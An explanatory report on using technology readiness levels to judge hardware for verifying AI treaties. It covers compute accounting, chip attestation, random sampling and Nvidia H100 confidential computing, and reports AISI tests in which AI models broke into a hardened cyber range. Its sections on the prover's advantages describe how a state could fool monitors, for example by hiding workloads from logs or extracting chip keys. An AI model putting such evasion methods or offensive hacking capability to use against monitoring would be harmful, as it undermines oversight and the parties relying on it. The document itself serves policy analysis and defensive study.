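# Technology readiness levels and the verification of AI treaties against state adversaries

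## What readiness levels measure and what treaty verification requires

A technology readiness level (TRL) grades the maturity of a technology from 1 to 9. The scale runs from level 1, where researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in actual operation. Governments use the grades when deciding whether to fund a technology or build it into a larger system. In the last few years, researchers have also begun to use this scale, or ones derived from it, to grade the equipment that one state would need to check whether another is keeping to a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). This use is unusual because the equipment would sit in the buildings of the government being checked, which may want it to fail.

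### The nine levels

A researcher at NASA, the US space agency, drew up a first version of the scale with seven levels in 1974, and formal definitions followed in 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The US Department of Defense adopted readiness assessments in the 1990s. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe the scale as a standard tool for acquisition and funding decisions, used by the European Commission and defence agencies, among others.

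NASA wrote its definitions for spacecraft. *Demonstrators for Industrial Cyber-Physical System Research* (Odyurt, Loendersloot and Tinga, 2025) reproduces the wording, in which level 7 calls for a demonstration "in a space environment" and level 9 for a system that is "flight proven". Other users have replaced space with their own setting. The table below follows the general version that GAO took from Department of Defense material, and lists the evidence an assessor would want to see for a piece of hardware. A breadboard, at levels 4 and 5, is a rough assembly of parts that engineers build to test whether a design works.

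| Level | Definition | Evidence for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Published research on the principles behind the technology |
| 2 | Technology concept or application formulated | Publications that outline the application and analyse the concept |
| 3 | Proof of concept for a critical function, by analysis and experiment | Laboratory measurements, compared with predictions |
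| 4 | Component or breadboard validation in a laboratory environment | Breadboard test results, with an estimate of the distance to the system's goals |
| 5 | Component or breadboard validation in a relevant environment | Results from a breadboard and its supporting elements in a simulated operational environment, with an account of how the simulation differs from the real one |
| 6 | System or subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Laboratory results from a prototype close to the final performance, weight and volume |
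| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | Results from a prototype in the operational environment, with the problems met and the plans to solve them |
| 8 | Actual system completed and qualified by test and demonstration | Results from the final configuration across the expected range of conditions |
| 9 | Actual system proven in successful mission operations | Operational test and evaluation reports |

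As a technology moves up the scale, engineers test a version closer to its final form, with more of the surrounding system and under more realistic conditions. A 1995 white paper by NASA's John Mankins, reprinted in a National Academies Press volume, gives an example of level 4. Engineers test a new control method for avionics in a laboratory, partly on a computer and partly with real components such as fibre-optic gyroscopes, using simulated vehicle inputs. For level 5, they would have to test the same parts with reasonably realistic supporting elements around them.

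NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering guidance, defines a TRL as a description of the performance history of a system, subsystem or component. To assign one, assessors establish what the developers demonstrated and under what conditions. Two of NASA's rules matter a good deal for treaty equipment. First, a system takes the level of its least mature element, so one part at level 2 keeps the whole system at level 2. Second, a system with a proven record drops from level 9 to level 5, at least initially, when its architecture and environment change, though it may rise to 6 or 7 if analysis shows that the new conditions are close enough to the old. By that second rule, a security feature with years of commercial service would arguably start again at level 5 when a treaty made it part of a monitoring system in another state's data centre.

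### Relevant and operational environments

Moving from level 4 to level 5, or from 6 to 7, depends on where the technology was tested. GAO defines the operational environment as one that addresses all the operational requirements and specifications of the final system. A relevant environment imitates the aspects of real operation that matter most and those that strain the technology hardest. For each technology, the assessment team bases the relevant environment on the aspects of real operation that put the technology's success at risk, and the team may choose a different test environment from the one the programme's manager picked.

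Assigning a readiness level takes much judgement. NASA acknowledges that an environment relevant to one application may not be relevant to another, and advises assessors to define their terms before they start. In NASA's 2013 hardware table, as GAO reprints it, the definition of level 6 refers to an operational environment, but the accompanying description refers to a relevant one. Agencies also define the levels differently. The US Department of Energy, which builds plants to treat radioactive waste, requires only a relevant environment at level 7, where a full-scale prototype can run on harmless substitutes. The complete plant runs on actual waste at level 8.

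GAO accepts level 6 in place of level 7 for space technology because a test in space before the mission would be impractical. Treaty equipment has a similar difficulty. Its operational environment is a data centre controlled by a rival government while the treaty is in force, so that environment does not exist before the treaty takes effect.

The nine readiness level definitions do not mention an opponent. For information technology, however, GAO's guide lists jammers among the threats in the physical environment, and it describes a security environment that includes the "nature of the cyber adversary" and the methods of attack. An assessor could therefore include a hostile state in the relevant environment and still follow the scale. But the definitions do not require this, and readers cannot tell from the number alone whether the assessor did it. Two teams could both award level 6 to the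 same device, one after an attack by a well-funded laboratory and the other after a month of undisturbed running. A passed test is also weak evidence of resistance to an opponent because attackers choose when and how to attack.

### What a rating is for

Organisations developed readiness assessment to avoid committing money too early. According to GAO, a technology typically moves from research into a formal acquisition programme at level 6 at the earliest, and preferably at level 7. GAO cites the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of 14 weapon systems linked by an information network, which still had critical technologies at low readiness levels nearly five years and $12 billion into development. GAO names insufficient oversight as one factor in the programme's later cancellation. It also cites a new generation of weather and environmental satellites. When two US departments committed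 to the satellites, only one of the 14 critical technologies was mature, and further testing showed that another was less mature than its rating.

The assessors also have to decide which technologies to grade. GAO counts a technology as critical if it is new or used in a new way, and if the system needs it to meet its requirements. In 2017 it criticised the US Navy for leaving several such technologies off the list for a new class of missile submarine, and so understating the programme's risk. Assessors of a treaty monitoring system could make the same mistake, for example by grading a sensor but not the seal on its casing.

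A TRL also does not predict how hard the next step will be. NASA uses a separate measure for this, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, and GAO notes that a readiness assessment does not assign a level of risk to a project. A satellite buyer can tolerate these gaps because it can run more tests and postpone the launch. A government that accepts limits on its own AI programme because it trusts the monitoring of a rival's programme has made a larger commitment, and it may not learn for years that the monitoring has failed.

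### Checking what another state does with its chips

Developers train an AI model by running a very large calculation over data, usually on thousands of specialised chips at once. Compute verification means checking claims about where such chips are and what their owners use them for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for working through hardware because chips are physical. They draw power, fill buildings and can be counted, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. A single company, TSMC, also manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

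The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, envisage an agreement between the United States and China in which each government would be both prover and verifier. Suppose the two have agreed on a maximum size for training runs. The prover declares that no training run on the chips in its data centres exceeded that size.

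Scher and Thiergart would test that claim by first locating the chips, then ruling out facilities that could not support a large run, and finally showing that the remaining facilities were being used for something else. For the last step they propose a method they call compute accounting. A data centre with N chips has N × T chip-hours available over T hours. If the verifier can confirm that V of these went to permitted work, and a forbidden run would need at least C, then the claim holds as long as N × T − V is smaller than C. As a hypothetical example, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If a forbidden run needs at least one million, the verifier has to confirm that more than 6.2 million, or about 86 per cent of the total, went to permitted work.

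The sum has to cover all sites together, because developers can spread one training run over several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. If the verifier checked ten sites separately and each left 0.9 million chip-hours unexplained, all ten would pass in the example above, even though together they would have hidden enough for nine violations. Undeclared chips also invalidate the calculation, because they make N wrong.

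The proposals for gathering the evidence fall into a few families.

- Inspection: people visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that the chips stay there.
- Chip location checks: a chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be.
- Attestation: a device issues a signed report about its identity or the software it runs, which a remote party can check, often with the help of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine.
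- On-chip metering: instruments in the chip or attached to it record what it does, for instance how much energy it uses or how much data it exchanges with its neighbours.
- Network taps with recomputation: taps copy the data that travels between machines, and the verifier runs a sample of the declared work again on trusted machines to see whether the results match.

Scher and Thiergart think that inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The other families depend on equipment that stays accurate while the prover holds it. A location check, for example, relies on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can answer the servers from another machine and make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not. Metering is limited because a power meter or traffic monitor outside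 the chip cannot show which calculation is running inside. Recomputation needs a data centre that both governments trust with sensitive work, and neither is likely to accept one that the other built alone.

Experts are sharply divided over whether hardware of this kind could work between rival states at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to "total impossibility". A shared measure of readiness would at least help them find out where they disagree.

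### Errors, secrets and the attacker

A verification system can fail by missing a violation or by accusing a party that has complied. A missed violation leaves one side bound by the treaty while the other gets ahead. A false accusation can drive an honest party out of the treaty or give a dishonest verifier a pretext to leave.

When a verifier checks declared jobs by recomputing them, tolerating larger mismatches reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss cheating. If the verifier re-runs a random one per cent of the jobs, and the prover has falsified k of them, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99 to the power of k. That is about 90 per cent with ten false entries, 37 per cent with a hundred, and less than 1 per cent with five hundred. The formula assumes that checking a false entry always exposes it. In practice, two honest runs of the same job may differ slightly because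 of rounding, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and a prover can exploit any increase in that tolerance. Too little tolerance causes false alarms. If one honest check in a hundred raises an alarm, a thousand checks a year produce about ten alarms against a compliant prover.

More intrusive checks would reduce both errors, but the state being checked will not want a rival to see its models, training methods or military uses of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts such as a data centre's location and capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. The brief mentions neutral data centres, jointly built and guarded, as one possible solution. It also considers confidential computing, in which code that both sides have reviewed runs on inputs that each keeps private, but doubts that this protection would hold against every state.

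The equipment therefore has to satisfy both the verifier, who fears that the prover will tamper with it, and the prover, who fears that the verifier has hidden a back door in it. For this reason, the UN brief calls for several states to audit the hardware and software together.

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, with what access and resources, and which attacks the system is meant to withstand. For treaty verification, Scher and Thiergart assume sophisticated and well-resourced states. This assumption is demanding because a state can use its own laboratories and intelligence services, has physical control of the equipment for as long as it likes, and can practise on spare copies. Designers can respond with tamper-proof equipment, which is meant to prevent interference, or with tamper-evident equipment, on which interference should leave traces that an inspector can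 find. Either claim means little unless it specifies whose interference the designers had in mind.

A rating of TRL 7 for a location device or a power meter means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Before giving anything up in exchange for such equipment, a treaty negotiator would need to know whether it has given correct readings, without false alarms and without leaking the owner's secrets, while a government that had it in its own building did its best to falsify the readings.

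## Why a passed test does not show resistance to an opponent

A test shows that a device worked under the conditions of the test. Engineers who conclude that it will keep working assume that future conditions will resemble the ones they tried. This assumption is mostly reasonable for a spacecraft, since radiation and cold do not adapt to its design. But a treaty monitoring device sits in a building whose owner can study its design and change the conditions in response.

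Readiness levels have a related gap even for ordinary commercial software. *SMART* (Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz, 2022) describes TRLs as one-dimensional because they show whether a technology can go into production but not how well it meets its requirements. The paper presents the lack of metrics for qualities such as cybersecurity and privacy as the key problem in applying readiness assessments to software.

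Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count a verification method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal their violations. They expect methods built into AI chips or attached to them to remain open to circumvention by such states until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. Many of the technologies they discuss have not yet been built or stress-tested.

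### The opponent's advantages

Testers usually try a device in the situations they expect and report how often it worked, but the prover looks for a situation in which the device fails and then creates it, perhaps with an unusual workload or a brief drop in voltage. A monitor that fails in one situation out of ten thousand will have an excellent test record, but it will still fail whenever the prover can create that situation.

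The prover will also know the monitor in detail, since both governments will have audited the equipment. With spare units in its own laboratory, the prover can practise attacks in private and use on the real monitor only one that has already worked on them. Published test reports show it which attacks are not worth repeating.

The prover owns the site and much of the hardware. It controls the power, cooling, network and staff, and all the monitor's inputs pass through the prover's cables and chips. Even an accurate power meter can mislead the verifier if the prover has moved part of the load to another circuit. Attestation on commercial chips has a similar problem, because the prover holds the processor that signs the report. The prover can also stage a power cut or a broken fibre and call it an accident, so a verifier who excuses every such fault gives the prover a way to switch the monitor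 off.

The prover can also attack the system at its weakest point. NASA rates a system at the level of its least mature element, which protects a buyer against one undeveloped part. This rule does not help when every part is mature and the weakness lies between them, for example in the procedure for replacing a broken sensor or in the laptop an inspector uses to read it. Assessors may never have given those a level. If five parts each work 99 per cent of the time and their faults are random and independent, all five will work together about 95 per cent of the time. This calculation does not apply to attacks, because the prover needs to defeat only one part on which the others depend.

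Baker and colleagues address this problem with six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so the prover would have to defeat every layer in place. Building several layers therefore helps, but only as long as they stay independent. The taps and the sensors would probably both need trusted computers to analyse their data. If they shared one cluster, a single break-in could defeat both layers, and assessors who graded the taps and the sensors separately would miss this.

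Finally, the opponent gains new tools after the test. The equipment stays the same while attacks on it get better or cheaper, so a rating that was correct when assessors gave it becomes too high.

The prover does have a serious handicap because it wants to stay hidden. A government that cheats on a treaty has to avoid detection every time, whereas a wartime enemy can attack a network openly a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. The government will refrain from cheating if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the resulting harm, exceeds what it hopes to gain. Verification equipment therefore does not have to be perfect. But the verifier still has to estimate the probability of detection against an opponent who is trying to lower it, and the usual test statistics do not provide that estimate.

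### Three illustrations

The numbers in the following examples are invented for illustration.

Suppose a monitor sorts workloads into permitted and forbidden by their pattern of power use. It classifies 198 out of 200 types of workload correctly, so testers who pick types at random will measure an accuracy of 99 per cent. The prover disguises its forbidden training run as one of the other two types, and the monitor is wrong every time. Finding a disguise that works takes at most 199 trials on a spare monitor. If the manufacturer repairs one of the two faults, the measured accuracy rises to 99.5 per cent and the prover uses the other fault.

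A better monitor in this example would make the blind spots useless. The disguise might slow the training run so much that it is no longer worth the trouble, or a second sensor might recognise the two types that the first one misses. A negotiator would therefore learn more from knowing which working disguise loses the prover the least computing, and how much it loses, than from knowing the average accuracy.

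In Illustration B, engineers run a device 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is just under 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. The engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, provided the device is later used under similar conditions.

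Now suppose that the 300 trials were attacks, and that all of them failed. The formula does not bound the next attacker's chance of success, because the attacks were not random draws from a fixed set of methods, and the next attacker can read about them and try something else. If attack number 301 succeeds, it will probably work on every unit of the same design, so the success rate of attacks can go from zero to nearly 100 per cent within a day. The 300 failed attacks do show that certain people, with certain methods and a certain amount of time, did not get in. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the attackers were and how much their methods differed. A dozen attempts by separate, well-equipped teams could be stronger evidence than 300 attempts by one team with one set of tools.

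In Illustration C, the verifier randomly rechecks each of the prover's records with a probability of 1 per cent, and the prover has falsified 300 of them. The probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Unlike the figure for the failed attacks, this one holds against a clever opponent, because the verifier makes the random selection and the prover cannot choose favourable conditions without knowing that selection in advance.

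The calculation holds only under certain conditions, which the prover will attack. One is that every workload is in the records. If the prover keeps 290 of the 300 violations out of the log and falsifies only the remaining ten, the probability of catching one falls to just under 10 per cent. If it keeps all of them out, the probability is zero. Sampling helps only with declared uses of computing, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared uses as a separate task.

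The sample also has to be unpredictable. A prover that knows the selection in advance will keep those records accurate and falsify others. A prover that learns the selection later, but before the verifier sees the records, can still correct them. If the prover hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of every record before the draw, the verifier can detect later changes because the fingerprints will no longer match. But the devices that make the log, compute the fingerprints and draw the random numbers may all be in the prover's building, in which case they need the same protection as any other monitor.

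### Ratings that expire

Kumari and colleagues point out that a readiness assessment describes a technology at one moment and becomes outdated as the technology and its environment change. They want assessors to repeat it regularly, but find that existing methods do not specify how often, or whether a repeat should cover the whole system or only its critical parts. For treaty equipment, the environment includes the opponent's tools, some of which are improving quickly.

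The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures one part of this change. It gives models hacking tasks and records how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a February 2026 estimate that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate in November 2025 was 8 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

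These figures are uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of those, so the tests could no longer measure the models' limits. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Still, other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. Working with ten security professionals, the firm found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for tasks that models complete half the time.

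As a rough illustration, suppose two governments reassess their monitoring equipment every two years. If the length of task that an AI attacker can handle doubles every 8 months, it grows eightfold between assessments. With a doubling time of 5.7 months it grows about 19-fold, and with 4.7 months about 34-fold. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a forecast. A longer task horizon also does not reduce a device's security by the same factor, and a very simple device may lose none. But a two-year-old assessment would show how the equipment performed against a much weaker attacker.

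*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, shows that the same system can resist one attacker and fail against another. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and it imitates the Windows network of a company doing sensitive research. Its builders gave it stronger security controls than earlier ranges and planted no route to compromise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

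The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without login credentials. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

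Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra won 11 out of 11, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault. Each model faced the same network every time, so its success rate there can be estimated statistically. If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on that network was above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, however many there were, could not have put a limit on the success rate of its successors. An assessor who had only the older model would have reported that the network withstood an autonomous AI attacker.

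How much this matters for treaty equipment depends on the test conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks. A state with its own models would do the same, so this gives a verifier little reason to discount the result. Other conditions did make the attack easier. Nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' protections for credentials was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services earlier than the designers had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

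A sealed network tap also has little in common with a company's Windows network. Zero Energy is stronger evidence about the computers around the tap, which would store and analyse its data, than about the tap itself. It provides no evidence about physical tampering.

Real attacks have changed less than the test results. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's annual review by the British technology trade association techUK, reports that none of the AI use the centre observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Most successful attackers still relied on familiar weaknesses, and intruders linked to states often used flaws that already had patches. This is only partly reassuring for a verifier, because an attacker who finds ordinary flaws faster and with fewer resources can defeat a monitor without inventing a new kind of attack.

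New attack tools also spread. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model whose weights anyone can download, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in earlier measurements. A government without a leading AI company of its own would therefore not have to wait long for similar tools.

According to Help Net Security, the NCSC advises British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to repair vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Treaty equipment would be hard to repair that quickly. If both governments have to audit every change to the software, a repair could take weeks or months, and during that time the prover would know which flaw the update was going to close.

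### Including the adversary in the relevant environment

Defenders of the standard scale can reply that no new scale is needed. Assessors who follow GAO's guide can already count a hostile state as part of the relevant environment.

The US Department of Defense has a comparable practice. Its operational testers first work with the people responsible for a system to look for its vulnerabilities. In a separate adversarial assessment, a red team then attacks the system's software and networks as an enemy would, while a military unit tries to carry out its mission. An assessor could demand similar tests before giving a treaty monitor level 6 or 7.

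This would solve a good part of the problem. A red team searches for blind spots, so it is far more likely to find one than testers who sample workloads at random. It can also attack the system as a whole, including the connections between parts that nobody graded. For example, AISI built the Zero Energy range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture, yet the models found a way past the router that the designers had not intended. A month of undisturbed operation might never have revealed that fault. The scale can therefore include an adversary, as the objection says, but "TRL 7 in an adversarial environment" would still leave out who played the adversary, what budget they had, and how long the result stays valid.

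Choosing who attacks the equipment in a test is harder for a treaty than for a weapon. In US defence testing, the red team works for the government that will depend on the system, and that government wants to learn of any flaw before its enemies do. For treaty equipment, the best-qualified attackers work for the two parties' intelligence services. The prover's service has a motive to hide any flaw it finds so that it can exploit it later. The verifier's service may be reluctant to show a rival what it can do. Private companies have less of a conflict of interest, but they may lack a state's secret techniques.

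Governments can at least check that such companies are competent. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the NCSC planned to launch a scheme in late 2026 to give assurance about suppliers of cyber adversary simulation. This would help buyers avoid a poor red team, but it would not by itself show that a good one can match a foreign intelligence service.

The attacker's budget strongly affects a test's result. AISI capped its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens, but allowed up to 100 million in its range experiments before Zero Energy and judged that performance would probably have kept improving with more. For Zero Energy, it expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could each have improved the results. At $168 a run, a state could buy nearly 6,000 runs for $1 million. A state also has resources beyond computing. Its laboratories can cut open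 chips, destroy as many spare units as they need and work for years, whereas a hired red team must finish by its contract date. A testbed built to be attacked, such as Lucid, does not remove this difference, because the result still depends on how long the attackers have and what they may destroy.

The assessment could expire after a fixed interval, or the parties could agree to repeat it whenever a markedly stronger model or a new laboratory technique appears. The second option follows the threat more closely, but a prover could deny that a new technique matters. Repeating the test is also harder once the treaty is in force, because the red team would need access to the units in use or to spares that both sides accept as identical. If the team finds a serious flaw, the two governments will have to agree on a repair while each holds the equipment used to monitor it.

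## Confidential computing: in commercial service but not secure against the chip's owner

The readiness level of the confidential computing feature in Nvidia's H100 depends almost entirely on who is attacking it. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which developers train most large AI models, and the feature keeps data secret while the chip processes it. Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud both have it in production, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), so a buyer would regard it as a finished product. Researchers have also proposed using it to verify AI treaties, in which case the attacker would be a government with the chip in its own building.

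### How the chip proves what it is

Companies have long encrypted data in storage and on networks. But a processor normally needs the data in readable form, and whoever administers the machine can copy it then. Confidential computing protects data during processing with a trusted execution environment (TEE). On a server with an Nvidia H100 GPU, the TEE begins in the central processor, usually made by Intel or AMD. It encloses a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the customer rents, and keeps the cloud company's system software out. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney 2023), a white paper from Nvidia, describes how the GPU joins the TEE. The virtual machine encrypts its data and leaves it in a shared part of memory. The GPU copies the data into its own memory, decrypts it, processes it and returns the encrypted results through the shared memory.

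Before the virtual machine sends any data, it must verify that it is connected to a real H100 in confidential mode. It does this through attestation, which relies on a private key unique to each chip. Nvidia burns this key into the chip's fuses during manufacture and destroys all other copies. Nvidia keeps the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them, and certifies that it belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

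Each time the chip starts, a fixed part of the hardware checks that the firmware, the chip's built-in software, carries Nvidia's signature, and the chip will not run firmware that fails. After every full reset, the chip generates a second key for signing reports and uses the first key to sign a certificate for it.

The customer's software then sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns a report containing this number and measurements (cryptographic fingerprints) of its firmware and settings, signed with the second key. Because the number is new each time, the customer's software can tell if the cloud company sends an old report.

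The last step takes place outside the chip. Normally, an online service run by Nvidia traces the signature through the certificates back to Nvidia, checks that none of them has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values for that model and driver. The customer receives the result and decides whether to proceed. A military data centre would probably have no outside connection. Such a site can run the check locally, but Nertney warns that its information on revoked certificates may be out of date.

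A valid report therefore establishes that a genuine H100 is running approved firmware in the right mode, but not what the chip computes afterwards. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the central processor issues a separate signed report on the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. This second report gives a verifier more information about the workload, but it covers only what was loaded at launch, and a treaty verifier has to account for months of work on every chip.

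Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover's chips could sign workload certificates, each confirming that a particular model came from particular code and data. A limited version already exists as open-source software. It is harder to ensure that the prover cannot delete a certificate or avoid producing one. Baker and colleagues outline a design for this that relies on a firmware check the prover cannot switch off.

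### What Nvidia sells and what it excludes

Nvidia markets confidential computing to hospitals, financial companies and public bodies that want to train AI models on sensitive data. It promises them protection against unauthorised access or changes, including by the company that provides the computing platform. Nertney lists three goals for the H100: the cloud company's system must not be able to read a customer's code and data, it must not be able to alter them, and basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections between components, must not reveal them.

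The white paper also lists sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service as attacks that Nvidia did not try to stop. For example, the H100 does not encrypt the data in its high-speed memory. This memory sits in the same package as the processor, and Nvidia considers it safe from common physical attack tools. The chip also cannot prevent a cloud company from cutting a customer's power or network connection.

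These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud service. A cloud company caught cutting open chips to steal a customer's data would lose business worth far more than the data. A customer whose machine stops working will notice at once and can move to another provider.

### The prover holds the chip

A treaty verifier is in a weaker position than a cloud customer, although neither trusts the party that holds the chip. The customer chooses the software that runs inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and wants the protection to work. Under a treaty, the prover holds the chip, owns the building and chooses the software. Unless the parties agree on software that reports to the verifier, the TEE will protect the prover's secrets from the verifier.

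Several features that protect customers would also help an operator hide treaty violations. The operator of an H100 server can turn confidential mode on and off. Each change forces a reset, which wipes the chip's memory so that the next user cannot read the previous user's data. A verifier therefore could not use that memory to learn what the chip had been doing before the reset.

The H100 also has internal counters that record how many operations it performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals to adapt these counters to measure how much computing a training run uses. But Nvidia disables the performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A treaty version would have to let the verifier see the totals without revealing the details of the computation.

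The prover also has more to gain from a physical attack. If it extracted a chip's private key, it could sign any report in that chip's name. Every H100 has its own key, so a prover hiding a run on 5,000 chips this way would need 5,000 keys. But a flaw in the firmware or the chip's design could affect all the chips at once and make the physical attack unnecessary.

Commercial users can also rely on Nvidia as a third party, but a treaty may have no equivalent. Nvidia signs the firmware, certifies the keys, supplies the reference values and usually runs the checking service. A Chinese verifier would have to trust an American company with all of this. An American verifier would have the same difficulty if China used chips from Huawei, which Baker and colleagues list among the designers that have built or announced a version of confidential computing.

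Baker and colleagues think that extensive disclosure of chip designs, together with inspection of the finished hardware, might deal with untrusted suppliers. They also suggest that an agreed verifier, instead of the manufacturer, could approve firmware. Outsiders are still far from able to check Nvidia's design this way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, concludes that the system's proprietary design, complexity and lack of public specifications hinder thorough verification.

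### RAND's finding and later chips

RAND, an American research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp and colleagues in January 2024. The paper looked for ways to limit how buyers could use American chips, according to the catalogue entry in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. An attacker could therefore have physical possession of the chips. As Ansari reports, the paper found that Nvidia's existing features served cloud customers who share hardware and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". It called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure in an adversary's possession.

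Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, closes some of the gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts both its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs. As of September 2025, no cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode.

The links between GPUs matter because a large training run needs many GPUs. Accounts of the H100's links differ. Nertney describes encrypted transfers between GPUs, with some loss of speed, but *Confidential LLM Inference* describes the direct links as unprotected, so secure traffic has to go through the host computer. Google Cloud's confidential service for the H100 requires a machine with a single GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

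Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, but relied on an older source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from August 2026, describes a system that encrypts the links between GPUs and combines CPU and GPU attestation. This is an advance for customers, but protecting the links within one system does not provide a complete record of the work in a data centre. The encryption could also hinder other forms of verification, because a network tap on an encrypted link would collect unreadable data unless the prover supplied the keys.

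None of these changes resolves RAND's main objection. In 2025, Baker and colleagues, including Kulp, gave several reasons to doubt the security features in the current and next generation of AI chips. They cited Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related hardware security. They also found that chip companies seldom invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that Nvidia had no programme to pay people who report flaws. Several experts they interviewed wanted a separate region of the chip dedicated to security, whereas Nvidia's GPUs use a processor that also has other duties.

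In 2025, academic teams broke the protection of commercially used TEEs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, as Ars Technica reported that October in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Ansari notes that makers generally place sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, but the article describes the latest attack as cheap and fairly simple. A treaty verifier therefore could not assume that only a state laboratory could carry out such attacks.

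There is still a case for using the feature. Baker and colleagues accept that existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough, and some hardware has become much harder to break. Methods for getting around the iPhone's firmware checks, for example, were common in the early and middle 2010s, but the publicly known ones now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. Baker and colleagues also require only tamper-evidence for the firmware check, provided that inspectors examine chips at random. Cameras or an enclosure around the chip could make undetected tampering harder still.

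AISI has already piloted confidential computing with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used it to run safety evaluations while keeping sensitive information confidential. The pilot is evidence that such evaluations can work between cooperating parties, but not that they can withstand a party trying to forge the result.

### One chip, two ratings

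The ratings in this table are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment. They apply to a single H100 in confidential mode.

| | Cloud privacy | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chip | The cloud company | The prover |
| Who chooses the software | The customer, who wants the protection to work | The prover, who may want it to fail |
| What the evidence must establish | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | The prover's account of the chip's work is true and complete |
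| Attacks to withstand | Software attacks and basic physical attacks | Any attack by a state with its own laboratories and plenty of time |
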